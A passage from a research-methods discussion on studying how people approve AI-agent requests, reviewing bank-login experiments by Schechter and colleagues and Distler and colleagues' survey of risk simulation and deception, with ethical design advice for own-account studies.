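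Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, tested whether this changes behaviour by asking 67 customers of one bank to log in and look up details such as the date of their last statement. Some participants played a doctor with a test account. Others played the same doctor but read that he was worried about the security of his password. The rest used their own accounts.

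The login page gradually looked less safe. When the browser's signs of a secure connection disappeared, all 63 people whose responses the researchers could verify still entered the password. The bank also showed each customer a picture they had chosen, to prove that the site was genuine. When that disappeared, 58 of 60 still entered it. Finally, a full-page warning advised them not to continue:

| Group | Entered the password despite the warning |
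|---|---|
| Played a role | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Played a role and read about the security worry | 12 of 17 (71%) |
| Used their own account | 8 of 22 (36%) |

Across all three stages, people using their own accounts were significantly more cautious than the two role-playing groups combined (p = 0.037), but not significantly more cautious than the ordinary role-players alone (p = 0.18). The evidence that role-playing makes people less cautious therefore depends partly on the role-players who had read about security, who were unexpectedly the least cautious group.

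The 36% is also uncertain. Three more people in the own-account group said they entered their passwords at the warning, but the software had no record of it, so the researchers left them out. Including them would raise the figure to 44% if they were right and lower it to 32% if they were wrong. Another three people refused to sign the consent form because they were concerned about their banking data, so a study that uses real accounts may miss the most careful people.

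*Commentary on new usable security research* argues that the study's results are overestimates because the researchers misunderstood how taking part in research affects people. Schechter and colleagues acknowledge that people may have felt safe in a university building, or obliged to finish because they were being paid $25. But they note that people at home may have stronger reasons to log in, such as a bill that is due. Similarly, Ruth has more reason to approve a lounge pass when she is actually stuck at an airport. We therefore can't assume that approval rates from a simulation are too high.

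Schechter and colleagues still consider role-playing useful for comparing security designs when every group has the same scenario. The protocol uses it this way to compare broad and narrow rules. To check the result, the researcher could repeat the comparison with a smaller group who have something real at stake.

The easiest way to give study participants a real risk is to use money. Distler, Fassl and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Empirical Methods and Risk Representation*, examined 284 papers on privacy and security. Of the papers that used only experiments, 73% simulated the risk. Only five of the 284 paid participants for behaving securely. They also describe an experiment outside their sample in which researchers gave participants a small deposit in an online account and told them how likely a hacker was to take it, with and without extra protection.

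An agent study could give each person 30 dollars and have the agent buy a real voucher of their choice. The agent could then propose a 3-dollar extra, such as faster delivery, and people would keep any money left over. This design would expose no personal data, but it couldn't show whether people would let an agent read their private messages.

### Using people's own accounts safely

In a study of private messages, the messages at risk must be, or seem to be, the participant's own. Schechter and colleagues followed a rule that would suit such a study: researchers may deceive participants only into believing they are less secure than they really are. Their login page looked unsafe, but the connection to the bank was encrypted throughout. The software recorded whether someone entered a password, but not the password itself. To prove they had logged in, participants reported details such as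 whether the number of pennies in their balance was odd or even.

Under the same rule, an agent could ask to read someone's recent messages and, if the person approved, only record the decision. Leaving the messages unopened also protects the people who wrote them, who never agreed to take part. An email that the study had planted would go no further than a dummy outbox, and the researcher could record whether the recipient was a friend or a stranger without keeping the name. It would break the rule to tell participants that an agent couldn't send email when it could.

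Distler and colleagues distinguish deception from partial disclosure, in which researchers describe a study's purpose broadly so that participants don't become unusually careful. Yan's consent form, which said that the study was about collaboration with an AI assistant, would probably count as partial disclosure. A fake request to read someone's messages is deception. Sixteen of the papers that Distler and colleagues reviewed used deception, and only ten of those reported telling participants about it afterwards.

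In four of the 16 studies, people had not agreed beforehand to take part. Such research can upset people even when an ethics board has approved it. In an earlier experiment, researchers tried to get students' login details by sending them fake emails that appeared to come from friends. The board had waived the need for consent, but many of the students felt angry and violated.

Participants who use their own accounts should therefore give consent beforehand and learn about the deception before they leave the first session. This conflicts with the protocol's final step, which asks them questions a week later. Ruth's later answers will partly reflect what she has learned about the study, but if the researcher waits until then to explain, she may spend the week believing that an agent has read her messages. Her peace of mind should come first, so the own-account group should skip the later questions,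 and the simulation can supply the evidence on changed preferences.

Another option is to avoid the deception. Distler and colleagues describe a study in which researchers warned participants that attacks were possible during the session but didn't name the source. Similarly, a researcher could say that some of the assistant's proposals will be simulated, without saying which. The drawback is that people may then take every prompt less seriously.

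Planted requests could also affect what people do after the study. Distler and colleagues warn that people who get used to simulated attacks may ignore real ones. When researchers explain the study to participants at the end, they should make clear that every later request is real.

Yan's study had no formal ethics review because Yan had no access to a review board. The study used imaginary accounts and actions, but a study involving people's real messages should not go ahead without an ethics review.

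Distler and colleagues want every such study to answer several questions, including whose data participants thought was at risk. The researcher can ask participants this at the end of the session, before explaining the deception. If most of the own-account group say that nobody's data was at risk, they were in effect role-playing too, and their results can't show how people behave when the risk is real.
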